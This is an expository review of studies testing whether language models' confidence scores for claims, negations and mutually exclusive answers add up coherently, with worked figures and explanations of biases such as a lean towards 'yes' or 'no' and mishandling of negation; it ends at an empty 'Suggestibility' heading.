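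In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested seven models on claims whose truth is uncertain, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o wrote the claims and their negations, and the researchers checked them by hand. They asked each model how confident it was in each statement, from 0% to 100%, and averaged five answers. The table gives the share of claim-negation pairs whose averages summed to less than 90% or more than 110%, first for direct answers and then with "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt.

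| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o (100 pairs; others 400) | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 52.9% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers asked GPT-4o for claims with probabilities between 10% and 90%, which leave more room for a gap than claims that are almost certainly true or false. The prompt may also have raised the rates, since it invited the models to "output moderate probabilities" when unsure. If a model gives 60% or 70% to anything plausible, its probabilities for a claim and its negation will sum to more than one when both seem plausible. However, the published rates don't distinguish sums that are too high from sums that are too low.

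Chance variation in the written number explains little. For the two GPT-4o models, Freedman and Toni also averaged the five numbers that the model was most likely to write, weighted by their token probabilities. The failure rates barely moved, at 54.9 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 58 per cent for GPT-4o. (This average uses token probabilities, but it isn't a truth score, because the tokens are numbers and not "true" or "false".)

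The problem can compound when later prompts include probabilities the model stated earlier. In some simulations of public opinion, a language model plays every member of a network. Each simulated agent sees a claim, its own previous probability and its neighbours' probabilities, then states a new probability, which its neighbours see in the next round. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) tested whether these updates depend on how the claim is worded.

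Suppose an agent starts by giving a claim a probability of 0.75, and its neighbours report 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. In the mirrored prompt, the negation replaces the claim, so the agent starts at 0.25 and the neighbours report 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Any evidence stays the same. Both prompts contain the same information, so the two answers should sum to one.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave a claim and its negation probabilities that summed to 1.18 on average across 2,304 agent states from a running simulation. On 48 real claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking collection, the sum exceeded one by 0.187 on average, and the mean absolute gap from one was 0.326. Some of the negations Imel and Qi wrote for these claims also changed the tense or modality, so not every pair was a claim and its exact negation.

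The researchers built 24 miniature worlds with just two possible outcomes each, such as a red token or a blue one, so that each outcome was the exact negation of the other. They also ran this test on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and both failed it, as did Qwen. Half of the prompts included a record, visible to the agent, of which outcome had occurred. On these prompts, Qwen's answers summed to exactly one in 215 of 288 pairs, but the mean absolute gap was still about 0.17, so the other 73 pairs must have missed by about two thirds on average. A gap above 0.5 is possible only when both scores are on the same side of 0.5, so many of these pairs were contradictions, with both outcomes rated likely or both rated unlikely. Sampling noise wasn't responsible, because on the six worlds where the researchers drew 80 answers to each prompt, Qwen gave the same number every time when the prompt included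 the record.

Unlike o1-mini, these models had much more trouble with the mirrored prompt than with a paraphrase, with a complement gap two to ten times as large as the change a paraphrase produced. This comparison is a little unfair, because a paraphrase alters one sentence, while the mirrored prompt also alters the agent's own probability and all of its neighbours'. A small model may therefore be mishandling the numbers rather than the negation.

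The errors persist, whatever their cause. Imel and Qi started two populations in mirrored positions. After five rounds, they no longer mirrored each other for any of the three models. With evidence provided, the average difference stayed between about 0.23 and 0.28 for Qwen and grew for the other two models.

### Too much "yes", or too much "no"?

The sums don't consistently fall above or below one. On the same 480 pairs, Qwen3.8-27B's truth scores sum to 0.74 on average and its stated probabilities sum to 1.05.

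To find where each error came from, Li and colleagues compared the average scores with their targets, 1/3 for positive statements and 2/3 for negated ones. Qwen's truth scores are too low by 0.095 on the positive statements and by 0.169 on the negated ones. Its stated probabilities are nearly right on the positive statements (+0.009) and too high on the negated ones (+0.046). Jev has the same mean signed gap as Qwen's stated probabilities, but most of its excess is on the positive statements (+0.047, compared with +0.007 on the negated ones).

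The information in the prompt can also change the sign of the gap. In the simulation that Imel and Qi studied, some agents had read an official source in an earlier round, but their later prompts no longer included it. The mean signed gap for those prompts was +0.185. When the researchers put the source back, the mean fell to -0.114.

Among their fact-checking claims, the signed gap was +0.349 for claims that the evidence supports and +0.025 for claims that it refutes. The excess therefore comes almost entirely from pairs in which the original claim is true and the researchers' negation of it is false. The refuted claims still had a mean absolute gap of 0.287, so their errors were large but mostly cancelled out in the signed average.

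The signed gap therefore depends on the model, the way of asking and the set of claims. For example, using the lean of Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities to correct its truth scores would make those scores worse.

### Are settled claims easier?

Jev's scores for a claim and its negation came closer to summing to one when it was confident. The mean absolute gap was 0.142 when its score for the positive statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that score was within 0.1 of either end of the scale. The gap was still smaller for confident scores when Li and colleagues measured it in log-odds, which stretch out the ends of the scale, so the difference isn't only because confident scores leave less room for a gap. Of the 31 pairs in which Jev answered "yes" to both claims, 22 were in the 0.3 to 0.7 group.

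Qwen's truth scores don't improve in this way. The mean gap was 0.296 in the least confident group, 0.333 in the middle and 0.272 in the most confident. Many of the confident pairs combine a score near 0 for "the label is X" with a score well below 1 for "the label is not X". This mismatch is hard to attribute to uncertainty about the label, since a score near 0 is already a firm judgment that the label is wrong.

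Each ChaosNLI item has labels from 100 people. Qwen's gap tended to be larger on items where those people disagreed more (a rank correlation of 0.45), even though Qwen's own confidence is a poor predictor of the gap. For Jev, the correlation with human disagreement was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

Putting the answer in the prompt doesn't reliably help either. In the miniature worlds, adding a record of the outcome reduced the gap for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B but increased it for Gemma-3-4B. In a sense this failure is more worrying than incoherence about an open question, because the prompt already gives the answer.

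None of these experiments tests truth scores on well-known general facts, such as which of two lakes is deeper. In both truth-score studies, the model makes a judgment about a text in the prompt, and the studies of stated probabilities mostly use forecasts, open questions or invented worlds. A model might do better on facts that appear thousands of times in its training data, or it might struggle with negated wording as Qwen3.8-27B does.

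### Size, training and reasoning

The gap falls steadily with size across the three JevK5 models, which is the clearest evidence that larger models do better. Freedman and Toni also attribute better results to size, but their figures fit this only loosely. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4o mini, and Gemma 2 9B did worse than the older and smaller Gemma 7B. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same number of parameters, yet their failure rates differ by almost 18 points. Qwen3.8-27B, three times the size of the largest JevK5 model, has a mean gap more than three times as large, though on different questions. Size probably helps within one family of models, but differences in how models are trained and how they are asked can easily outweigh it.

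None of these studies tested a model before and after chat training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so they don't show its effect. The nearest comparison is between Jev and open language models without special tuning. Li and colleagues cite a code repository called Jevify that measures the sure loss over several kinds of related question, including negation pairs. Jev's loss was 0.081, compared with 0.141 to 0.205 for the open models. This suggests that training a model to return probabilities can reduce incoherence. But Jev may differ from the other models in many ways, and since its design is secret, nobody outside TypeSafe can isolate the effect of the training.

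Asking models to reason step by step before answering barely changed the average failure rate in Freedman and Toni's test, which was 72.7 per cent with reasoning and 72.1 per cent without, although Freedman and Toni say it helped smaller models somewhat. Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee coherence either, as o1-mini's poor results show.

Newer models may gain more. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence, but do far better with modern reasoning and the ability to run code. This result is encouraging but indirect, because revising a probability when the prompt supplies the starting point and the evidence is a different skill from judging a claim and its negation consistently in separate conversations.

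Reasoning also makes truth scores harder to test. Once a model has written an argument that ends "so the claim is true", the probability of "true" as its next token mostly reflects that argument. Another run might produce a different argument and a very different score. A fair test would have to average over many runs, which the studies of truth scores described here didn't do.

### The frontier models of 2026

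No one appears to have published a test of truth scores on negation pairs for the frontier models of 2026. Li and colleagues mention a study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) in which GPT-5, a model from 2025, gave almost perfectly complementary probabilities. The nearest evidence on newer models is from Andrews and Sarkar, who tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked each model to state the probabilities of 14 events about a stock's next-day return, each in a separate session. The events form seven complementary pairs, but Andrews and Sarkar published the guaranteed profit over all 14 together, with no separate figure for negation.

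The guaranteed profit still puts an upper limit on the gap. A pair's guaranteed profit is half its absolute gap, and adding more events can only increase the profit, so a model's mean gap can't exceed twice its mean profit. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, had the lowest profit, 0.002, so its mean gap was at most about 0.004, far smaller than any gap in the other studies. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest profit, 0.199. This allows a gap of up to about 0.4 but doesn't show that there was one, since the incoherence could lie in other relations between the events. The frontier models' profits fall between these two.

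The near-perfect result for GPT-OSS-120B may not carry over to other questions. The prompt listed the stock's returns on the previous 60 days, so a model could estimate each probability by counting. The result was also fragile, since irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a note that the user felt optimistic about the stock, could raise the profit by an order of magnitude.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its complement in the same prompt, incoherence fell, and when they asked about all 14 events at once, it almost vanished. But a model given both questions can answer the second by subtracting its first answer from one, so coherence within one prompt is much weaker evidence that the model's judgments agree than coherence across separate prompts is.

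## Do mutually exclusive answers get probabilities that sum to at most one?

The probabilities often sum to more than one, and the excess can be much larger than for a negation pair. The scores for a claim and its negation can total at most two, but those for ten mutually exclusive answers can total ten. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of Kang Ji-hwan, a South Korean actor. A model with no information about him may give a probability of 0.6 to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 0.6 to the claim that he was born in 1990. These two years alone total 1.2, and asking about other years could raise the total further.

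### Collecting and merging answers

Researchers run the test by collecting several answers to one question, asking about each answer in its own prompt, merging the answers that mean the same thing, and adding up the scores. The answers usually come from the model itself. Sampling its responses is inefficient because a model tends to repeat the same answer, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin used beam search where they could. Beam search extends several partial answers at once, keeps the most probable ones, and ends with a list of different answers.

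To merge answers, they used a small classifier that estimates whether one statement entails or contradicts another. If two answers on the list entail each other, each gets a weight of about a half. An answer that doesn't contradict the model's main answer gets a weight near zero. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, when asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*. The reference answer is "a machine gun".

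| Answer | Truth score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A gun (main answer) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The raw scores add up to 7.83 and the weighted scores to 5.91. The weights work well for the pickles and the secret weapon, but they treat a gun and a set of keys as incompatible, although a cello case can hold both. Part of the excess over 1 may therefore come from answers that aren't really exclusive, though a score of 1.00 for the gherkins is still hard to defend.

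A question about a number avoids this problem. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. The correct answer is three. The model answered 17 and gave that a truth score of 0.85, but it gave 0.90 to both three and eleven, and the scores for all the candidate answers added up to 6.19. In a version that used stated probabilities, the model judged each whole number from one to ten separately, giving 100 per cent to eight of them and 80 per cent to the other two. These are illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such totals are.

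Duplicates can also get very different scores. In another example, Qwen3-8B scored a claim about an actress's role at 0.07, but at 1.00 when the same claim contained stray asterisks. With a weight of one half each, the two copies contribute their average, about 0.5, to the sum, but neither score seems to reflect a stable judgment.

### Totals for right and wrong answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured total confidence on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. They had Qwen3-8B produce ten answers to each question, asked about each answer separately, and computed its truth score by single-query normalization, so the total for a question could be anything from 0 to 10. They then compared the totals for questions the model had answered correctly with the totals for those it had answered incorrectly.

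Three outcomes were plausible. If a model can detect when it lacks the relevant information, it should reject every candidate on the questions it gets wrong, so the totals for those questions should be near zero. If its wrong answers are firm misconceptions, it should accept one answer and reject the rest, as it does when it is right, so the totals should be similar for right and wrong answers. If it tends to accept unfamiliar claims, the totals should be higher for wrong answers.

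The results mostly fit the last of these. Totals above one were common even when the model was right, and the mean and median totals were higher when it was wrong. But many of the totals for wrong answers were near zero, so the model rejected nearly everything it was shown on those questions. The higher mean comes from a long tail of questions on which it accepted several rival answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found the same pattern with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for frontier models, and with claims from generated biographies. They attribute it to suggestibility and based a repair method called DINCO on it.

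In the same study, the answer that Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate also had the highest truth score on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. The other 408 may reflect a deep conflict between what the model says and what it judges to be true, but the cello example suggests that near-ties could explain some of them. When four answers all score 1.00 to two decimal places, tiny differences decide which one ranks first.

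### Longer lists, larger totals

Matta and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They used a language model to group responses that gave the same answer, then averaged the scores within each group and added up the averages. The total differed from one by an average of 4.132 for truth scores and 5.055 for stated probabilities.

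These figures depend heavily on how many different answers the model gave. Suppose a model scores every answer at 0.9. If all 16 responses agree, the total is 0.9 and the error, its distance from one, is 0.1. If they contain six different answers, the total is 5.4 and the error is 4.4. If all 16 differ, the error is 13.4. The model is equally ready to accept an answer in all three cases. Matta and colleagues found that nearly all the scores in their study were at the extremes of the scale. When every score is close to 1, the error is roughly the number of different answers minus one.

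The average question must therefore have produced at least five or six different answers, since no total can exceed the number of answers in it. More samples or a higher sampling temperature, which makes responses more varied, would probably have raised the error further. So would a grouping model that counted two phrasings of one answer as two answers. An average error of 4 on this test and an average total of 4 on Wang and Stengel-Eskin's lists of ten therefore don't measure the same thing, and both figures are hard to interpret without the length of the list.

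Matta and colleagues also count a total below one as an error, even though the sampled answers may not include the correct one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which trains models to reason about their own uncertainty, requires only that the total not exceed one when answers may be missing.

The difference matters for at least one model in the results. On a subset of 200 questions, Llama 3.2 3B's stated probabilities had an error of exactly 1.000 with no variation. The model got no question right, and its calibration error was zero. These figures would be consistent with the model stating a probability of 0 for every answer and every answer being wrong. In that case its probabilities were coherent and accurate, but the test still gave it an error of one on every question. Five of the other models had errors between 3.6 and 7.5, which are possible only if their probabilities summed to well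 above one.

Matta and colleagues also computed a third measure, the share of the 16 responses that gave each answer. If nine responses give 1980, four give 1990 and three give 1985, the shares are 0.5625, 0.25 and 0.1875. This measure has no error because the shares are fractions of the same 16 responses, so they sum to one for any model. Matta and colleagues point this out and include the measure only as a baseline. The shares may be useful estimates of confidence, but their sum can't show whether the model's judgments conflict.

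### A fixed set of options

Tests that use questions with a fixed list of options don't depend on sampling. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked for the model's confidence in each option in turn on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. Exactly one option is correct, so the four scores should sum to one.

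Their squared errors give a lower bound on the average totals. For the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, the mean squared error of the truth scores was 0.652 per option, or 2.61 per question. The correct option can contribute at most 1 to that, so the three wrong options must contribute at least 1.61. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number itself, so the scores of the wrong options alone must sum to at least 1.61 on average. By the same reasoning, the stated probabilities sum to more than 1.4 on average for four of the six chat models in the study. For the other truth scores, the errors are too small to show by this method whether the average total exceeds one.

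In some cases, these models did much better before chat training. The average score can differ from 0.25, the share of options that are correct, by at most the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the untuned Llama 3.1 70B this error was 0.027, so its average total for four options must lie between 0.89 and 1.11. Totals on individual questions could still be further from one, because high and low totals can cancel in the average. The model's squared error was 0.099, compared with the 0.188 it would have had by giving every option 0.25. The untuned Gemma 3 4B also had an average total close to one, but its squared error was 0.188, so its scores were barely more informative than a constant.

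The total also depends on who appears to have proposed the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each option either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The truth score averaged 0.158 higher when the option appeared as the model's reply, which adds 0.63 to the average total for four options. At least one of the two average totals must therefore differ from 1 by 0.3 or more.

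### Checking every sum at once

Checking a single total is a weak test when the questions are related in several ways. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry and colleagues show that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60 per cent probability to Russia controlling at least 70 per cent of Donbass at the end of October 2026 and, in a separate chat, 80 per cent to Russia controlling at least 75 per cent. These outcomes are neither negations of each other nor mutually exclusive. But the first answer implies a 40 per cent probability that Russia controls less than 70 per cent. That outcome and "at least 75 per cent" are mutually exclusive, yet their probabilities sum to 120 per cent.

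The arbitrage measure in Andrews and Sarkar's *Dutch Books for Language Models* finds conflicts like this automatically. The paper divides a stock's next-day return into four ranges, with boundaries at minus one, zero and plus one standard deviation. The actual return will fall in exactly one of them. The ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples.

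The researchers then look for the best set of bets against the model's probabilities for these events. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. If range j occurs, the bets pay

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ - pᵢ),

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i includes range j and 0 otherwise. A computer chooses the stakes to make the smallest of the four payoffs as large as possible, while keeping the total size of the stakes to one dollar. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve exactly and quickly.

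In one of their examples, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between minus one and zero, 0.3833 to one between zero and plus one, and 0.8167 to one between minus one and plus one. The first two should sum to the third, but they sum to 0.7833. The program buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The tickets' payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps a third of the difference, about 1.1 cents.

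The profit also limits how far the probabilities of the four single ranges can be from summing to one. A trader can always bet a quarter of a dollar on every range or against every range, so the guaranteed profit is at least a quarter of the difference between the sum and one. GPT-OSS-120B's mean profit was about 0.002, so its four probabilities missed a total of one by less than 0.01 on average. That is much closer to one than the totals of five and six on trivia questions, where there were no past returns to count.

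Even so, the profit was at least 0.1 cents per dollar in 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and date, and at least one cent per dollar in six of them. Rounding could explain only 0.005 cents per dollar. Random variation wasn't the main cause either, since 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

Andrews and Sarkar report that incoherence grows when the events have richer logical relations. They showed the model the returns of two stocks and added questions about both at once, such as whether A's return would be in its lowest range and B's in its highest. Adding these 16 joint events raised the profit by 0.0024, which is more than the profit in the original test. But adding events can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of the same size, eight events. In a "linked" set, four joint events add up exactly to one of the single-stock events.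 In a "dispersed" set, each joint event is part of a different single-stock event and must only be no more probable than that event. The linked sets gave a higher profit than the dispersed sets, by about 0.001 with two stocks and by 0.002 in a similar comparison with two days.

This probably reflects the test more than the model. If the model answers each question in its own session, its answer can't depend on which set the question will end up in. The linked sets expose errors that were already there, because an exact sum is easier to violate than an upper limit. But the model's answers about a single stock became less coherent when the prompt also showed another stock's returns, and that effect does seem to come from the model.

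Irrelevant details had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most of the notes raised the profit significantly. The largest increases came from a remark that the person felt optimistic and a remark that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" raised the profit measurably. A number like this makes the probabilities inconsistent if it pulls every answer towards it, because four mutually exclusive ranges can't all have a probability near 70 per cent.

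Additions to the prompt that looked useful had mixed effects. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced the profit. Telling the model to count the returns, use the proportions as starting estimates and then apply judgment increased the profit a great deal. Counts alone would give coherent probabilities, so the most likely cause of the increase seems to be that the model adjusted each answer's probability separately.

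### Why not ask about all the answers together?

Listing every answer in one prompt takes fewer queries than asking about each separately, and the probabilities usually sum to one. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested a prompt that asks for several guesses and their probabilities in a single response. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, uses a prompt stating that multiple-choice probabilities "must sum to 1" and giving an example with 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. A total of one in response to that prompt shows only that the model followed the instruction.

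Wang and Stengel-Eskin make this objection to joint prompts, and their procedure avoids the problem. They got the list of one to ten years for the Mufti of Tunisia from a prompt that asked for ten guesses with probabilities. They then discarded the probabilities and asked about each guess again in a fresh prompt.

Sometimes the probabilities sum to one because the researchers' software rescales them. *Probability Contracts* (2026) does this with the next-token probabilities of the listed answers, though it also records their total before rescaling. Published totals therefore need a description of how the probabilities were collected. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), for example, scores forecasts by whether the probabilities of a complete set of exclusive outcomes sum to roughly one. A bad score counts against the model however the probabilities were collected, but a good score is impressive only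 if the model considered each outcome separately, and is close to meaningless if it saw them all together.

Separate prompts are also closer to how people use these systems, because different users ask about different outcomes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that a model that receives each question independently has no mechanism for keeping its forecasts consistent.

However, there is a serious objection to using separate prompts. Wang and Stengel-Eskin concede that giving 60 per cent to both birth years may not be strictly irrational, because the two prompts contain different information. Suppose that people who ask whether someone was born in a particular year are right half the time. A model with only this information should assign 50 per cent to 1980 when asked about 1980, and the same to 1990 when asked about 1990. Ten such prompts, each about a different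 year, would give probabilities that sum to 5 without any inconsistency, because each probability is conditional on somebody having suggested that year.

Matta and colleagues reject this kind of excuse. They argue that asking someone in one conversation whether it will rain, and in another whether it will rain and be cold, doesn't exempt the answers from the laws of probability. This is right if the person has the same information both times. But if the question itself is evidence, the information differs, and a total above one could reflect a mistaken assumption about where the candidates came from. That assumption would be badly wrong in these tests, because at most one candidate in ten was correct.

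A prompt could separate the two explanations by listing all the candidates every time, stating that at most one is correct, and asking about just one of them. Li and colleagues did this with their three labels. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's prompts for trivia questions and Matta and colleagues' truth-score prompt show a single candidate answer and don't say where it came from. Matta and colleagues' prompt for stated probabilities tells the model that the answer is its own guess, but doesn't list the rivals.

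## Why do the sums fail?

Different faults can make a sum miss its target by the same amount, so the sum alone doesn't show what went wrong. But the faults leave different patterns. For example, the error may grow or shrink as the model becomes more certain, and it may appear in one test or both. The numbers in the calculations below are invented for illustration unless they come from a named study.

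### A lean towards "yes" or "no"

The simplest possible explanation is that the model favours "yes" or "no" whatever the claim. Suppose its credences are coherent, but a bias towards "yes" adds 1 to the log-odds of every truth score, ln(p/(1 - p)). Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 in a claim and its negation then become scores of 0.73 and 0.73, which sum to 1.46. Credences of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.996 and 0.027, which sum to 1.02. The bias pushes every such sum above 1, by a lot when the credences are near 0.5 and by very little when they are near 0 and 1. A bias towards "no" pushes the sums below 1 in the same way. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.27 and 0.27, which sum to 0.54.

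The total for exclusive answers rises in the same way. Five equally likely answers go from 0.2 each to 0.40 each, for a total of 2.02. If the model instead gives one answer 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each, the total rises only to 1.09. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.72 and each probability by less than that, so a total that starts at one stays below 2.72, however many answers there are. Reaching a total of six would take a lean of at least 1.8.

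People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this bias, using classification tasks on legal texts, and concluded that in English they lean towards "no", whether "no" signals agreement or disagreement. But the published counts suggest that four of the five models lean towards "yes" on two opposite questions, "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" For a consistent model, the shares of "yes" answers to the two should sum to one. They sum to 1.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.20 for Mistral Small, 1.28 for Gemma 2, 1.30 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.98 for GPT-4o.

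Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the models' answers with their choices on a neutral two-option question. For the "disagree" question, Braun compared how often a model answered "no" with how often it had chosen the second option, although "no" to that question means the first option. The results on the legal texts therefore suggest that four of the five models lean towards "yes", though some of the extra "yes" answers may come from mishandling "disagree".

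*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others strongly biased towards "no". *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave more "no" answers and negative judgments when they had to choose between two answers than when they used a continuous scale. Qwen3.8-27B shows a similar difference in Li and colleagues' data, where its truth scores for negation pairs sum to well below one and its stated probabilities to slightly more than one. Its truth scores for the three exclusive labels also sum to only about 0.72 on average. A bias towards "no" would lower both truth-score totals.

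A strong lean could also explain why Qwen's gap stayed large even when its score for the positive statement was close to 0. Suppose the model's credence in a label is 0.2 and the lean subtracts 2 from the log-odds. The positive statement then scores 0.03 and its negation 0.35. The positive score is so low mostly because of the lean, rather than because the model firmly rejects the label.

When a model answers a yes/no question, it can be biased towards a word, an option's position or a verdict for or against. Huang (2026) measured these biases separately in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by asking ten frontier models about moral dilemmas. The prompts varied whether they asked if the model approved or opposed, and which option came first. Some replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without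 reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last, but almost none towards either verdict.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the reverse, with almost no bias in the yes/no format but a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict with neutral labels. Most likely, a pull towards the word "no" had cancelled the pull towards the affirmative verdict in the yes/no format. Two truth scores that sum to one could also contain two errors that cancel out. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, though, so these pulls may be smaller for questions of fact.

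If a word causes the lean, changing the word should change the scores. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tried answer codes in which "no" or "0" meant that an answer was correct. Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts scored 0.479 against the true labels when "no" meant correct, which is about as good as guessing. They scored 0.754 when "0" meant correct. So the model could follow a reversed code, but not one that clashed with the usual meaning of "no". *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) removes the effect of the label by choosing at random whether A or B stands for "true".

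### Trouble with "not"

If a model overlooks "not", it gives a claim and its negation similar scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 sum to 1.8, and scores of 0.1 and 0.1 sum to 0.2. The sum is therefore above 1 for claims the model accepts, below 1 for claims it rejects, and close to 1 for claims it scores near 0.5. A lean, by contrast, shifts the sum in the same direction for every claim, and shifts it most for claims scored near 0.5. Prompts that ask about one exclusive answer at a time contain no "not", so overlooking it can't explain totals of five or six in that test.

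Kassner and Schütze pointed out in 2020 that models of the BERT generation, which fill in a missing word in a sentence, often choose the same word when the sentence is negated. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, reran 51 of their prompts. RoBERTa-large chose the same word for the sentence and its negation in 32 cases, and BERT-large did so in 30. Both models completed both "A teacher is most likely teaching at a" and "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a" with "school".

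Asher and Bhar also offer a proof that such errors are unavoidable, but it applies to the probability that a model writes each sentence, not to its truth scores. A language model divides a total probability of one among all possible strings of words. Some of it goes to other strings, so the probabilities of A and not-A must sum to less than one. The truth scores for a pair come from two separate prompts, each of which already contains its sentence, so the proof doesn't rule out that they sum to one. In fact, when Asher and Bhar trained the larger BERT and RoBERTa models to answer questions, the models always correctly answered whether there had been a car of a certain colour, both after "there was a red car" and after "there was no red car".

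Harder material still caused errors. Asher and Bhar asked Llama 2 7B whether one sentence entailed a second, contradicted it or did neither. The model was right 78 per cent of the time when neither sentence contained a negation, 71 per cent when the second contained one, and only 12 per cent when the first did.

More recent studies of models' internal workings suggest that "not" does affect their answers, but too weakly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right word in 92 to 97 per cent of prompts without a negation, but only 45 to 58 per cent of those with one. Yet adding "not" moved their preference in the right direction at least 95 per cent of the time. The researchers traced many of the errors to attention modules in the later layers,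 which promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog". Switching those modules off raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64 and 69 per cent.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found the same weakness in newer models by asking questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer for 52 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without the negation, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for about 40 per cent. The open models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it. The researchers also found that negation changes a model's internal activations in a similar direction for very different questions. This suppresses the original answer, but sometimes too weakly to overturn a strong preference for it.

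To negate a claim properly, a model has to reverse its log-odds, so 1 becomes -1, a push of 2, and 3 becomes -3, a push of 6. If negation were instead a fixed push of 2, the scores for a claim and its negation would have sums furthest from 1 where the model was most confident. A claim with log-odds of 1 scores 0.73, and its negation would score 0.27, which is right. But a claim with log-odds of 3 scores 0.95, and its negation would score 0.73, giving a sum of 1.68.

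Still, completing a sentence isn't the same task as judging one, and "What is not the capital of Spain?" is such an odd question that a model might take the "not" for a mistake. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is closer to the tests in question. Laubrock asked open-weight models whether statements were true, including negated statements about geography, and compared models before chat training (base models) with the same models after it. In every model, a probe could read the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly from the activations. Several base models' answers didn't reflect it, and chat training fixed this, so the fault in those models lay in turning what they represented into an answer. However, Laubrock measured how well the answers separated true statements from false ones, and a model can do that perfectly even when a bias toward one answer keeps its probabilities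 from adding up.

The measured gaps suggest that ignoring "not" explains at most part of the failure. Qwen3.8-27B's truth scores for Li and colleagues' 480 positive statements averaged about 0.24, so it probably answered "yes" to around a hundred of them. If it had ignored "not", it would have answered "yes" to their negations too. But it hardly ever answered "yes" to both a statement and its negation, and it often answered "no" to both, which looks much more like a lean towards "no".

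We can estimate the two faults separately from Imel and Qi's signed gaps, which were +0.349 for supported claims and +0.025 for refuted ones. Overlooking "not" should raise the first gap and lower the second by about the same amount, while a lean towards "yes" should raise both. If so, the lean accounts for the average of the two gaps, 0.187, and trouble with "not" accounts for half the difference between them, 0.162. The split is rough, since not every negation was exact, but it suggests that both faults contributed.

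### Suggestibility

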